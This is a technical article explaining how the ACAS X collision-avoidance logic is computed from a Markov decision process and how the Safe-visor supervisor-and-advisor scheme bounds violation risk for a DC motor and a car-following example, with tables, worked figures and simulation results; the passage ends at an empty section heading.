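In 2009, the FAA began formal research into a system that would derive its advice from a Markov decision process. *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) describes a research prototype with five state variables.

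| State variable | Values in the model |
|---|---|
| Altitude of the other aircraft relative to one's own | −1,000 to 1,000 feet, in steps of 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute, in steps of 250 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | the same range and steps |
| Time to closest horizontal approach | 0 to 40 seconds, in steps of 1 |
| Current advisory and time until the pilot responds | 23 combinations |

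Multiplying the number of values in each row gives 8.7 million states. The actions are the advisories. At first, the system can stay silent or advise a climb or descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute. After issuing an advisory, it can strengthen it to 2,500 feet per minute, reverse its direction, weaken it or end it.

In the simplest version, the pilot responds to the first advisory after exactly 5 seconds, accelerating at 1/4 g, and to later ones after 3 seconds, at 1/3 g. An aircraft that is not following an advisory receives a random vertical acceleration each second, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 feet per second squared. To reduce computation, the software replaces the bell curve with five cases. Neither aircraft accelerates in the first case, which has probability 1/3. In the other four, each with probability 1/6, one of the two aircraft accelerates up or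 down at 3 feet per second squared.

The event to avoid is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The prototype uses the following costs:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| First alert | 0.01 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 |
| Reversing an advisory | 0.01 |
| Each second without an alert | −0.0001 |

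The last entry is a small reward that encourages the system to end an advisory once the danger has passed. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos chose the costs "somewhat arbitrarily", and later versions use different values and additional terms.

### From costs to a look-up table

The calculation is the backward recursion for minimum risk with one extra term, the immediate cost C(x,u) of action u in state x:

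J(n+1, x) = min over u of [C(x,u) + Σ T(x′|x,u) · J(n, x′)].

Here n is the number of seconds until closest approach. At n = 0, J is 1 if the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically and 0 otherwise. If all the other costs were zero, J would be the minimum probability of a near mid-air collision.

The table took less than a minute to compute on one processor core and filled 263 megabytes. Every second in flight, the software looks up the expected cost of each available advisory and picks the advisory with the lowest cost. If the state falls between grid points, the software interpolates the costs rather than the advisories, because it cannot average "climb" and "descend".

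In one simulated encounter, the costs 15 seconds after the start were 0.012 for a descent, 0.013 for no advisory and 0.020 for a climb, so the prototype advised a descent. It later strengthened the advisory, and the aircraft passed 396 feet apart vertically. In the same encounter, TCAS II advised a climb and reversed it ten seconds later, and the aircraft passed 94 feet apart.

Engineers cannot judge millions of table entries by reading them, so they plot the best advisory for selected slices. The plots revealed some unexpected advice. When the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the prototype delays its alert until it is clearer which one will end up higher. If its own aircraft is already climbing fast, it may advise a climb even though the other aircraft is above, because too little time remains to pass below. It issues no first alert in the last 5 seconds, because the pilot in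 the model could not respond in time.

### Why an alert has a cost

An alert with a penalty of 0.01 is worthwhile only if it lowers the expected sum of the other penalties by more than 0.01. Suppose two aircraft are due to pass 500 feet apart vertically, and the chance of a near mid-air collision is 0.002 if the system stays silent and 0.0001 if it alerts. With a penalty of 1 for a near mid-air collision, and ignoring the smaller penalties, the expected penalty is 0.002 for silence and 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101 for an alert, so the system stays silent. An advisor that minimised only the collision probability would alert, because 0.0001 is less than 0.002.

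That advisor would alert whenever doing so reduced the risk, even by one in a billion. Since the random accelerations always leave some chance of a collision, it would interrupt pilots throughout ordinary traffic. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos varied the alert cost from 0 to 1 in simulation. When the cost was close to zero, the system alerted in practically every encounter and prevented practically every near-collision. At higher costs, it alerted less often and prevented fewer near-collisions.

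The alert cost is a form of penalty weight. A cost of 0.01 makes one near mid-air collision as bad as 100 alerts, and a cost of 0.1 makes it as bad as 10. In a version designed to cope with several levels of random acceleration, raising the cost from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the share of encounters with an alert from 96% to 83%, but raised the probability of a near mid-air collision from 0.0003 to 0.0029. The higher cost therefore avoided about 50 alerts for each additional near mid-air collision, which is between the 10 and 100 alerts set by the two costs.

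Minimising the collision probability in the model could increase it in real traffic, because the model contains only two aircraft and its pilot does not lose trust in the system. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos warn that excessive alerts can send an aircraft towards a third one and make pilots less likely to comply. Penalising alerts allows some extra collision risk in the model in exchange for fewer alerts, and the alert cost roughly represents these missing dangers as well as inconvenience to pilots.

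Designers could instead issue an alert whenever the probability of a near-collision without a manoeuvre exceeds a threshold. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, concluded that this approach may come close to the best logic but will not match it, because it ignores the value of waiting. If waiting another second would show whether the intruder will pass above or below, and would still leave time to act, it may prevent both a needless alert and an advisory in the wrong direction.

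The ACAS X designers judge their penalty weights by the resulting safety and alert rate. They can plot one against the other for many alert penalties and choose the penalty that gives the fewest alerts at the required level of safety. If the model is right, no other logic can achieve that level with fewer alerts. The required level is still a threshold, but the designers apply it in testing rather than inside the advisor.

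### Uncertain positions and unpredictable pilots

The table assumes the system knows the exact state, but an airliner's sensors do not provide it. The simulated TCAS sensor has a typical error of 50 feet in distance and 10 degrees in bearing, and it receives the other aircraft's altitude in steps of 25 feet. The prototype therefore keeps a set of possible states, each with a probability, and averages the table's costs over them.

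Suppose the aircraft have a 0.6 chance of passing safely and a 0.4 chance of being on course for a possible collision. The penalty for silence is 0 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, for an average of 0.02. The penalty for an alert is 0.01 in the first case and 0.015 in the second, for an average of 0.012, so the system alerts. A system that based its decision only on the most likely state would have stayed silent.

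This averaging is approximate because it assumes the uncertainty will disappear at the next step. It can work badly when one action would reveal much more about the state than another, but that matters little here because climbing and descending give about the same information about the other aircraft's position.

The time to closest approach is also uncertain, since either aircraft may turn. The prototype calculates a probability for each possible time and weights the costs by those probabilities. In a million simulated encounters with perfect sensors, it had 540,113 alerts and 2 near mid-air collisions, while a version that used a single estimate of the time had 939,745 alerts and 1 near mid-air collision. Weighting by probability thus reduced alerts by over 40%, and the difference of one near-collision is too small to interpret.

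Pilots' responses are also uncertain. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) replaced the fixed 5-second delay with a 1/6 chance each second that the pilot begins to follow a first advisory. The average delay is still 5 seconds, but after ten such chances about 16% of pilots have not responded. The system uses the aircraft's vertical speed to update the probability that the pilot is complying, and can strengthen or reverse its advice accordingly.

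The tests used half a million encounters from a model based on nine months of US radar data. The table gives near mid-air collisions per million encounters.

| Simulated pilot | Logic built for a fixed delay | Logic built for a random delay | TCAS II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | 58 | 59 | 113 |
| Random delay | 140 | 72 | 269 |

Planning for a random delay had almost no downside when pilots responded on schedule, and it halved the risk when they did not. The alert rate rose only from 11.5% to 12.9% of encounters, compared with 47.5% for TCAS II. However, neither of the study's random-response models includes a pilot who deliberately does the opposite of the advisory, as happened at Überlingen, so the results show robustness to slow and inattentive pilots but not to all pilots.

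### Tuning the costs

A low collision risk and few alerts did not guarantee advice that pilots would accept. Holland and colleagues describe fifteen months of tuning that produced nine versions of the logic for airliners. The team compared each version with TCAS II on safety, disruption to traffic and acceptability to pilots, then changed the costs that seemed responsible for any weakness.

The first version reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS II. In one encounter it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and prohibited a second one by making its penalty infinite. The final version issued about two-thirds fewer reversals than TCAS II.

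The early versions also issued fewer alerts overall than TCAS II, but more that required a climb or descent. The team raised the general penalty for alerting and added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds. The system then more often advised pilots to level off, which many already intended to do, or to avoid climbing or descending too fast. It strengthened its advisories 6% more often than TCAS II because it started with milder ones.

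The computer found the best advice for a given set of costs, but the method still relied on people to recognise bad advice and work out which cost to change. This is easier than rewriting interlocking rules. As the infinite cost shows, one table can contain both penalties and strict prohibitions.

### Simulated risk and alert rates

The size of the improvement over TCAS II depends heavily on the encounters simulated. The first two tests below used Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos's prototype, with a million encounters each. The third used the final version from the tuning programme, with millions of encounters.

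| Encounters | Measure | TCAS II | Optimised logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on stress test, perfect sensors | Near mid-air collisions per million | 169 | 3 |
| | Encounters with an alert | 99% | 69% |
| US radar-based model, realistic sensor errors | Near mid-air collisions per million | 143 | 70 |
| | Encounters with an alert | 50% | 20% |
| US radar-based model, tuned version | Risk with the system ÷ risk without it | 3.60% | 1.48% |

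The prototype appeared more than 50 times safer in the stress test, but the aircraft in that test moved exactly as the prototype's model assumed. Under the radar-based model, which had a different structure, the advantage fell to a factor of two. The lower figure is the more credible estimate for real traffic, and it is still a large improvement for a system that alerts less than half as often.

The tuned version itself caused more than half of the near-collisions that remained, by moving aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely. Unnecessary advice can therefore be dangerous even when the pilot follows it perfectly.

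Holland and colleagues measured alert rates separately, by replaying more than 100,000 encounters from around 21 busy US terminal areas. ACAS X issued 50% to 59% fewer alerts than TCAS II, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses, and 67% fewer when the aircraft were 500 feet apart under the visual procedure. These comparisons probably overstate ACAS X's advantage, because the recordings include only encounters in which TCAS alerted and so omit any in which ACAS X alone would have alerted.

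The advantage did not extend to every procedure. An earlier version issued 2,783 more alerts than TCAS II during approaches to parallel runways, where aircraft fly close together on purpose. In response, the designers created a separate variant, ACAS Xo, with a table suited to such operations. The crew can apply ACAS Xo to a selected aircraft while the standard logic covers all the others.

### Advice to a pilot and automatic manoeuvres

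Frequent false alarms can reduce safety by making pilots trust the system less. Suppose an advisory cuts the risk of a near mid-air collision from 0.1 to 0.001 when the pilot complies and has no effect otherwise. With 95% compliance, the average risk is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.006. If false alarms reduced compliance to 80%, the risk would be about 0.021. A more sensitive system could easily lose more safety through reduced compliance than it gained by alerting earlier. However, a pilot who can see the other aircraft may have a good reason to disregard an alert.

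The ACAS X family includes versions for unmanned aircraft. *ACAS X*, from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, lists ACAS Xu for large ones and ACAS sXu for small ones, alongside ACAS Xa for airliners and ACAS Xr for helicopters and urban air mobility. The versions for unmanned aircraft can trigger an avoidance manoeuvre automatically, as Auto GCAS does near the ground.

Automatic action removes the pilot's response delay, so the system can decide later, when it is much clearer whether a manoeuvre is necessary. An aircraft in level flight that accelerates upwards at 0.25 g until it reaches 1,500 feet per minute, then holds that rate, takes about 5.5 seconds to climb 100 feet. If the pilot takes 5 seconds to respond, the system must alert about 10.5 seconds ahead. Under the prototype's random accelerations, the standard deviation of the other aircraft's predicted altitude is roughly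 60 feet over 10.5 seconds but just over 20 feet over 5.5 seconds.

However, a false alarm has worse consequences in an automatic system, because the aircraft manoeuvres without a pilot judging the advice first. Unmanned aircraft may also need to turn rather than climb, which complicates coordination. When two aircraft manoeuvre vertically, one can climb while the other descends, but when they turn, the safest pair of manoeuvres is sometimes in the same direction and sometimes in opposite directions. The penalties that suit an airliner's crew therefore do not carry over directly to an unmanned aircraft.

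### Approval and use by 2026

The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the FAA approved ACAS Xa under Technical Standard Order C219, and that the International Civil Aviation Organization ratified it in November 2022 as the next-generation standard for collision avoidance. A technical standard order sets the minimum performance that equipment must meet but does not require airlines to install it. *SESAR Solution PJ.11-A1* (2019), a European study by the SESAR Joint Undertaking, had assessed the costs and benefits of a possible deployment with no change to the cockpit interface.

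Testing continued after approval. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (July 2025) described ACAS X as an upgrade that the laboratory was testing. In the article, James Kuchar, who helps to lead the laboratory's air traffic control division, said that TCAS is safe but tends to give false alarms when aircraft fly close together, as they do more often now than in the 1980s.

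Interest in ACAS X grew after an army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025, killing 67 people. Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* (2025) argues that ACAS X might have prevented the collision. TCAS II normally sets its sensitivity by altitude, and at the lowest setting it issues no climb or descend advisories. Any benefit from better logic so close to a runway would also depend on whether ACAS X was allowed to issue advisories there and whether both crews could act on them in time.

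*US-Fluggesellschaften rüsten Flugzeuge mit Anti-Kollisionssystem nach* (2026), on the German news site airliners.de, reports that some US airlines have since begun to add another form of collision warning before any law requires it. The equipment, called ADS-B In, receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast. ACAS X can use these broadcasts to locate traffic more precisely, but installing a receiver does not by itself replace the advisory logic of TCAS II.

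## Computing the advisor for two cars and a DC motor

Engineers compute the Safe-visor advisor's table in advance, as they do for ACAS X, but the computation also allows for the errors from dividing continuous states into cells, so it gives a proven upper limit on the violation probability. Two examples are a car that follows another car and a direct-current (DC) motor that must keep its speed within certain bands.

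### The first version and a heated room

Zhong and colleagues first presented Safe-visor at a conference in 2019. They borrowed the idea of a sandbox from computer security, where it isolates untrusted software from the critical parts of a machine. The specification in this version was always a set of safe states that the plant must not leave. In one example, the temperature of a room must stay between 19 and 21 °C for six hours, in 40 steps of nine minutes. The heater setting u can take any value from 0 to 0.6, and the temperature x follows the equation

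next x = (0.978 − 0.05u) · x + 2.5u − 0.022 + noise,

where the noise has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C.

The team divided the temperature range into 2,000 cells, each 0.001 °C wide, and the heater range into 25 settings. An extra state, the sink, stands for every temperature outside the range, and no action leads out of it. For each cell and setting, the software starts from a representative temperature in the cell and uses the bell curve to compute the probability of landing in each cell or in the sink. This produces a finite Markov decision process, on which the basic recursion for minimum risk can run.

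The recursion gives the lowest risk in the finite model, which may differ from the lowest risk in the room. Suppose the room starts at 19.01 °C. At the full setting of 0.6, the next temperature averages 19.50 °C, and the chance that noise takes it below 19 °C is about 0.6%. But if each of the 25 settings is the midpoint of its interval, the highest is 0.588, and the chance rises to about 0.8%. With the advisor in sole control, 0.82% of a million simulated runs left the safe range. Nearly all of that risk therefore comes from the first step, and the coarse heater settings probably account for about a fifth of it.

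The 2019 method had no bound on such differences. Zhong and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that only experiments could confirm its guarantee. Their 2021 version adds a bound and covers specifications that depend on the past.

### Writing the motor's rules as an automaton

The motor turns at about one revolution per second, or 6.28 radians per second (rad/s). For seven minutes, in steps of 0.02 seconds, its current must stay between 0 and 2.4 amperes and its speed between 4.71 and 7.85 rad/s. If the speed ever enters an inner band from 5.89 to 6.68 rad/s, it must stay between 5.50 and 7.07 rad/s from then on. (In multiples of π, the inner band runs from 1.875π to 2.125π. The paper's text once prints the upper end as 2.215π, apparently by mistake.)

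A speed of 5.3 rad/s is therefore acceptable before the motor has entered the inner band and a violation afterwards. Engineers track this with a deterministic finite automaton, which is a small set of memory states with a rule that gives the next memory state from the present one and the latest output. The motor needs three memory states. The table gives the next memory state for each speed if the current is within its limits.

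| Present memory state | 5.89 to 6.68 rad/s | Rest of 5.50 to 7.07 rad/s | Rest of 4.71 to 7.85 rad/s | Any other speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not entered | entered | not entered | not entered | violated |
| Entered | entered | entered | violated | violated |
| Violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

If the speed is 5.3, 5.6, 6.0, 5.6 and then 5.3 rad/s, the memory state is "not entered" for the first two values, "entered" for the next two and "violated" for the last. The advisor plans for each pair of plant state and memory state, so it can choose different voltages at the same speed and current.

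The example barely tests this memory, because the simulated motor starts at 6.28 rad/s, inside the inner band. The automaton switches to "entered" at the first reading, and for the rest of the run the speed only has to stay between 5.50 and 7.07 rad/s.

### Required and forbidden outcomes

In the car example, the state consists of the distance between the cars and their two speeds, and the advisor controls the car behind. Within eight steps, the distance must enter the range from 0 to 3 and then stay there for three steps. It must never leave the range from 0 to 10. Six memory states are enough to record success, failure and progress towards the goal.

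For the motor, the automaton recognises the forbidden outcome, and the advisor minimises the probability of reaching it. Zhong and colleagues call this problem "worst-case violation". For the cars, the automaton recognises the required outcome, and the advisor maximises the probability of reaching it, which they call "robust satisfaction". A success probability of at least 0.93 means a violation probability of at most 0.07. The cars have a deadline, so any failure shows up after finitely many steps.

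The recursion counts a violation when it is unclear whether the motor has broken a rule, and it doesn't count a success when it is unclear whether the cars have reached the required range. Both choices make the guarantee more cautious.

### Cells, memory and a smaller model of the cars

Zhong and colleagues divided the motor's permitted speeds and currents into 40 intervals each, which gives 1,600 cells, or 1,601 states with the sink. They also divided the voltage, which ranges from 0 to 9 volts, into 40 levels. The transition table holds a probability for every combination of present state, action and next state. These 1,601 × 40 × 1,601, or about 103 million, numbers take up 820 megabytes at 8 bytes each.

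This table grows with the square of the number of states, and that number grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Dividing each of the cars' three variables into 100 intervals would give a million states. With 20 actions, the table would contain 20 trillion probabilities and take up about 149,000 gigabytes of memory.

The team therefore reduced the car model to a single variable that stands for the distance:

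next distance = distance + 0.347û + 0.0159 × noise.

Here û is the model's action, and a hat marks the model's quantities. The model has 101 states (100 intervals and a sink), and its transition table takes up 1.55 megabytes. Without the reduction, the table would have needed about a hundred million times as much memory and been impractical to compute. However, the reduced model leaves out the cars' speeds, so the actual distance can drift away from the modelled one.

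### Keeping the plant close to its model

Two numbers describe how closely the plant follows its finite model. The first, ε, is the largest permitted difference between their outputs. The second, δ, is the highest probability that the match between them breaks in a single step. The formal definition uses a set of matched pairs (x, x̂), each made up of a plant state and a model state, and has three conditions:

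- The starting states form a matched pair.
- The outputs of every matched pair differ by at most ε.
- For every matched pair and every model action û, there is a plant action u after which the next states also form a matched pair with probability at least 1 − δ.

The third condition requires a formula that translates the model's action into one for the plant. For the motor, the formula adds two terms to the voltage from the table: a correction and a term for the motor's slight nonlinearity. The correction lowers the voltage by about 0.06 volts for every 0.1 rad/s by which the motor runs faster than its model.

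The motor's ε follows from its published coefficients. With the correction, each step shrinks the gap between plant and model to at most about 57% of its previous size. Rounding the model's next state to the centre of a cell then adds at most 0.049, half the diagonal of a cell. A gap of at most ε therefore becomes at most 0.57ε + 0.049 after one step. This is within ε if ε is at least 0.049 / (1 − 0.57), or about 0.114, which matches the paper's value of 0.1138. The gap combines the differences in speed and current, so the speed alone can differ by at most 0.114 rad/s.

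Random noise doesn't widen the gap between the motor and its model, because the software applies the same noise to both. It calculates the noise by subtracting the predicted next state from the measured one. *Formal Methods for Sandboxing Controllers in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, 2023) shows that the error from noise vanishes when the model keeps all of the plant's state variables, which is why the motor study could use δ = 0.

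The cars' model cannot reproduce the noise exactly, because much of the noise affects the speed of the car in front, which the model leaves out. The gap between the model and the cars therefore depends on the size of the noise, which has no upper limit. Zhong and colleagues set δ = 0.01, so the match must hold for 99% of noise values, and obtained ε = 0.798.

In Zhong's search for these values, the engineer fixes δ and tries many combinations of ε and the factor by which the gap shrinks. For each combination, an optimisation program looks for a correction that achieves that factor within the plant's limits on its actions. The engineer accepts the combination if the remaining errors from noise and rounding are small enough for that ε.

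An ε of 0.798 is large when the cars must come within a distance of 3. The recursion can guarantee that they have done so only if the modelled distance is below about 2.2. The model's action is limited to between −0.3 and 0.3, so the modelled distance can change by only about 0.1 per step. In the example, the modelled distance starts at 2.55 and needs four of the eight steps to get below 2.2, even though the actual distance is 2.5 and already in range.

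### The recursion with both kinds of error

For a forbidden outcome, the recursion on pairs of model state x̂ and memory state q is

V(n+1, x̂, q) = (1 − δ) · min over û of Σ T(x̂′|x̂,û) · V(n, x̂′, q′) + δ.

As in the basic recursion, V is 1 after a violation and otherwise starts at 0. The next memory state q′ depends on the plant's output, which the table predicts only to within ε. The recursion therefore checks every output within ε of the prediction and uses the q′ with the highest remaining risk.

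Suppose the motor has not yet entered the inner band and the model's next speed is 5.85 rad/s. With ε = 0.114, the motor's actual speed could be anywhere from 5.74 to 5.96 rad/s, so it may have crossed into the band at 5.89 rad/s. If the remaining risk is 0.0002 for "not entered" and 0.0010 for "entered", the recursion uses the larger value, 0.0010.

Suppose one voltage leads to this state with probability 0.3, and otherwise to a state with a risk of 0.0004. The voltage's total risk is 0.3 × 0.0010 + 0.7 × 0.0004 = 0.00058. With δ = 0, the recursion compares this value with those of the other voltages. With δ = 0.01, the value becomes 0.99 × 0.00058 + 0.01, or about 0.0106, almost all of which comes from δ.

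For a required outcome, the recursion maximises the probability of success S:

S(n+1, x̂, q) = (1 − δ) · max over û of Σ T(x̂′|x̂,û) · S(n, x̂′, q′).

Here q′ is the possible memory state with the lowest chance of success. There is no δ to add at the end, because the recursion does not count success after the match has broken. Once q records success, S is 1.

Zhong proves that these recursions give guarantees at least as strong as those of an earlier method based on the same kind of relation. Another older approach bounds the error in the final probability instead, and this bound can be useless for long horizons. In one of Zhong's examples, a simulated quadrotor had to stay within 0.7 metres of a moving vehicle's position for 1,200 steps. That approach gave an error bound of about 36,000 for a probability, which can only lie between 0 and 1. A reasonable bound would have needed a grid so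 fine that its transition table took up 2 × 10¹⁹ gigabytes. Using ε and δ, Zhong proved a violation probability of at most 0.74% from the chosen starting state, with a table of about 7 gigabytes.

### What δ costs over a long run

Each step adds to the bound at least a fraction δ of the probability not yet counted as a violation. After n steps, the bound on the violation probability is therefore at least 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, even if the advisor's actions are perfect.

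| δ | 8 steps | 100 steps | 21,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.077 | 0.634 | practically 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.095 | practically 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000008 | 0.0001 | 0.021 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cars have a horizon of eight steps and a tolerated violation probability of η = 0.1. If they need all eight steps to succeed, δ alone accounts for 0.077 of that. After 100 steps, the same δ would give a bound of at least 0.63, which is too high to be a useful guarantee.

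The motor runs for 21,000 steps with η = 0.001, so δ would have to be below about 5 × 10⁻⁸. Keeping both of its state variables, which gives δ = 0, was therefore almost necessary.

These minimum values come from the method of proof and may greatly overstate the danger. When a match breaks, the model no longer reliably shows where the plant is. The plant may still be well within its limits, but the recursion counts every broken match as a violation because it has no information about what happens next.

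For a longer horizon, a designer could choose a smaller δ and accept a larger ε. This can be a good trade because very large values of normal noise are rare. The match must hold for noise of up to 2.6 standard deviations to cover 99% of values, and up to 4.9 to cover all but one in a million. Moving from the first level to the second would reduce δ by a factor of 10,000 while less than doubling the part of ε that comes from noise.

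The limit may be the strength of the controls. The actuation of the car behind ranges from −8 to 8. According to the published coefficients, correcting the largest permitted gap can require an actuation of about 5.2, while the model's own action contributes less than 0.1. A larger ε would require larger corrections.

### What finer grids cost

Zhong and colleagues repeated the motor computation with six grids. In the table below, the usable width is the width of the band from 5.50 to 7.07 rad/s after subtracting ε at both ends. The recursion counts a model speed outside this narrower band as a violation, because the motor's actual speed might be outside the original band. The transition table sizes assume 40 actions and 8 bytes per number.

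| Grid | States | ε | Usable width (rad/s) | Transition table | Supervisor's average time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 101 | 0.502 | 0.57 | 3 MB | 0.24 |
| 20 × 20 | 401 | 0.230 | 1.11 | 51 MB | 0.26 |
| 30 × 30 | 901 | 0.152 | 1.27 | 260 MB | 0.32 |
| 40 × 40 | 1,601 | 0.114 | 1.34 | 820 MB | 0.38 |
| 50 × 50 | 2,501 | 0.091 | 1.39 | 2.0 GB | 0.44 |
| 60 × 60 | 3,601 | 0.076 | 1.42 | 4.2 GB | 0.50 |

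The full band is 1.57 rad/s wide, so the coarsest grid makes almost two-thirds of it unusable. Only two of that grid's ten speed intervals have their centres in the usable part. Finer grids lowered the bounds on the violation probability, but with diminishing returns. Going from 10 × 10 to 20 × 20 adds 0.54 rad/s of usable width, while going from 50 × 50 to 60 × 60 adds only 0.03 rad/s and doubles the size of the transition table.

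The supervisor's running time matters less, averaging 2.5% of the 20-millisecond control period even with the finest grid. However, a real-time system also has to meet its deadline in the slowest case, which an average doesn't show. The 40 × 40 grid looks like a sensible compromise for this motor. For a plant with more state variables, memory would be the main obstacle.

### Using the table on the plant

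The policy is a table with one action for each combination of model state, memory state and number of steps left. The motor's table has about 67 million entries, from 1,600 cells, two memory states in which a violation can still be avoided, and 21,000 steps. The table's size grows in proportion to the horizon, as Zhong points out. The recursion must process the steps in order, but it can process all the states within a step in parallel.

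While the motor runs, the advisor does the following at every step:

1. It works out the latest noise from the measured state and uses it to update the model state.
2. It updates the memory state from the motor's measured speed and current.
3. It looks up the model's action for the new pair and translates it into a voltage.

The model state belongs to a simulation that runs beside the motor and stays within ε of it, so this state is not always the cell that contains the motor's present state. But the memory state comes from the measured output. Whether the motor has entered the inner band is uncertain only during the advance computation, when the future outputs are unknown.

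### Assumptions behind the bound

The bound depends on the noise model. Zhong and colleagues assume that the noise has a known distribution and is independent across steps. For the motor, its standard deviation is 0.01 for both speed and current. If an unexpected load slowed the motor by a further 0.01 rad/s at every step, the software would treat the effect as noise that averages one standard deviation below zero. Under the noise model, an average this low over 100 steps has a probability of less than 10⁻²². The advisor would still detect the drop in speed and could respond, but the violation probabilities in its table would be wrong.

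When the advisor alone controlled the motor, all 100,000 simulated runs satisfied the specification. This is evidence that the computation is correct, but it doesn't test the noise model, because the table and the simulation used the same one. For disturbances with known limits but no known distribution, Zhong offers a version that assumes the worst case within those limits.

The method also assumes that sensors measure the full state exactly. If the speed sensor reads 0.1 rad/s too high, the measured speed may be within 0.114 rad/s of the model's while the true speed is up to 0.214 rad/s away, nearly twice the ε that the recursion allows. The motor could then cross a limit in a state that is safe according to the table. Zhong and colleagues left plants with incomplete or uncertain measurements to future work.

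## When the supervisor hands control to the advisor: the motor and a quadrotor

The advisor's table gives the safest voltage for every state of the motor, but it doesn't account for the speed the operator wants. At every step, the supervisor therefore decides whether the primary controller may depart from the table. Zhong and colleagues published a rule for this decision and a theorem that the rule keeps the total violation probability within η. The rule worked well in their simulations, but a two-step example shows that the theorem is false as stated. A stricter rule restores the guarantee.

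### The match check

The supervisor runs a match check on each proposed action, then a risk check. The match check is needed because the table's risks apply only while the plant's output stays within ε of the finite model's. The advisor translates a model action into a plant action, but the supervisor starts with the proposed plant action and looks for a model action that would keep the plant and model matched at the next step with probability at least 1 − δ. If there is none, it rejects the proposal without estimating the risk.

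With the motor's published coefficients, this check is tight. The motor and its model may differ by up to 0.114, and rounding can account for 0.049 of that, which leaves about 0.064 for everything else. Each volt of difference between the proposal and the translated model action adds 0.57 to the gap, so a difference of up to 0.114 volts is acceptable. The model's 40 voltages are 0.225 volts apart, so the nearest one is never more than 0.1125 volts away. When the motor and the model agree exactly, every voltage in the model's range passes, though those midway between two model voltages pass narrowly.

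If the motor runs 0.1 rad/s faster than the model, the two still match, but this gap uses up most of the 0.064. A proposed voltage must then lie within about 0.05 volts of one of the suitable values, and more than half of all voltages do not. The supervisor can therefore reject a harmless voltage just because the model has no action close enough to it. Dividing the voltage range more finely would help, but the transition table grows in proportion to the number of actions.

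### The risk check

The supervisor cannot compute the true risk of the whole run, because it does not know what the primary controller will propose later. Nor does it know what the controller would have proposed in states that the plant never reached. The estimate therefore assumes that the advisor takes over for good immediately after the proposed action. For an exact model, the formula is

estimate = 1 − S × (1 − R).

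S is the product of the survival probabilities of all past steps. A step's survival probability is the chance, given the state and action at the time, that the step would not cause a violation. R is the expected minimum risk after the proposed action u:

R = Σ T(x′|x,u) · V(n, x′),

where n is the number of steps left after the action. The supervisor accepts the proposal if the estimate is at most η.

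Suppose S is 0.98 and R is 0.03. The estimate is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.0494, so the supervisor accepts the action at η = 0.05. If the earlier steps had been riskier and S were 0.97, the estimate for the same action in the same state would be 0.0591, and the supervisor would reject it.

The supervisor counts risks that the plant has already survived because η limits the violation probability of the whole run, as judged from the start. Some runs that take a dangerous step do not survive it, so the step's risk still counts towards that limit. A supervisor that ignored past risks could repeatedly accept a risk of 0.05.

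This memory has a drawback for the primary controller, because S can never rise. Once S falls below 1 − η, the estimate exceeds η for every proposal, however safe, and the advisor keeps control until the end of the horizon. Steps under the advisor's control also reduce S. With η = 0.01, eleven steps with a violation risk of 0.001 each bring S down to 0.999¹¹, or about 0.989, which is below the threshold of 0.99.

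When the model is not exact, the supervisor multiplies each factor by 1 − δ and uses the worst memory state within ε. If several model actions match the proposal, it uses the one with the highest estimated risk. The cars' automaton recognises success, so the supervisor estimates the probability of failure. It multiplies the chance that the cars have not yet succeeded by the chance that the advisor would fail from here, then adds an allowance for broken matches. The calculation is quick because each step adds one factor to S and the advisor's table already contains the minimum risks.

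### Simulations of the motor and the cars

Zhong and colleagues simulated each plant 100,000 times. The motor's primary controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to follow a target speed, while the cars' primary controller chose its actuation at random. The result for the cars under supervision comes from Zhong's thesis.

| | Motor | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated violation probability η | 0.001 | 0.1 |
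| Runs that satisfied the specification, primary controller alone | 0% | 55.87% |
| Runs that satisfied the specification, with supervisor and advisor | 100% | 100% |
| Acceptance rate | 84.73% | 27.27% |

With no violation in 100,000 runs, the true violation probability is below about 0.00003 at 95% confidence. That is more than 30 times lower than the motor's η and more than 3,000 times lower than the cars'. The supervisor was therefore much stricter than the designer's tolerance required, and with a less cautious estimate it could have accepted more proposals from these controllers.

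The motor's target speed explains most of the rejections. The target was 6.60 rad/s for most of the run but dropped to 5.59 rad/s between steps 10,000 and 12,500. That is 0.09 rad/s above the band's lower limit of 5.50 rad/s, which is less than the 0.114 rad/s by which the motor may differ from its model. Those 2,500 steps make up 11.9% of the run, but the supervisor rejected 15.3% of all proposals. It therefore rejected at least 3.4% of all proposals at other times, when the target was well inside the band.

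The supervisor also returned control to the network afterwards. If it had accepted every proposal up to step 12,500 and none later, the acceptance rate would have been only 60%, so the motor's S must have stayed above 0.999 well beyond the difficult period, at least in most runs. This is a good result, given that the network broke the specification in every run on its own.

The car tests measure safety but not usefulness. A random controller has no task, so the acceptance rate of 27.27% gives little idea of how often the supervisor would interrupt a competent driver. The specification was also fairly easy to satisfy because the cars started inside the required range. Random actuation alone succeeded in more than half of the runs.

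### A two-branch test of the theorem

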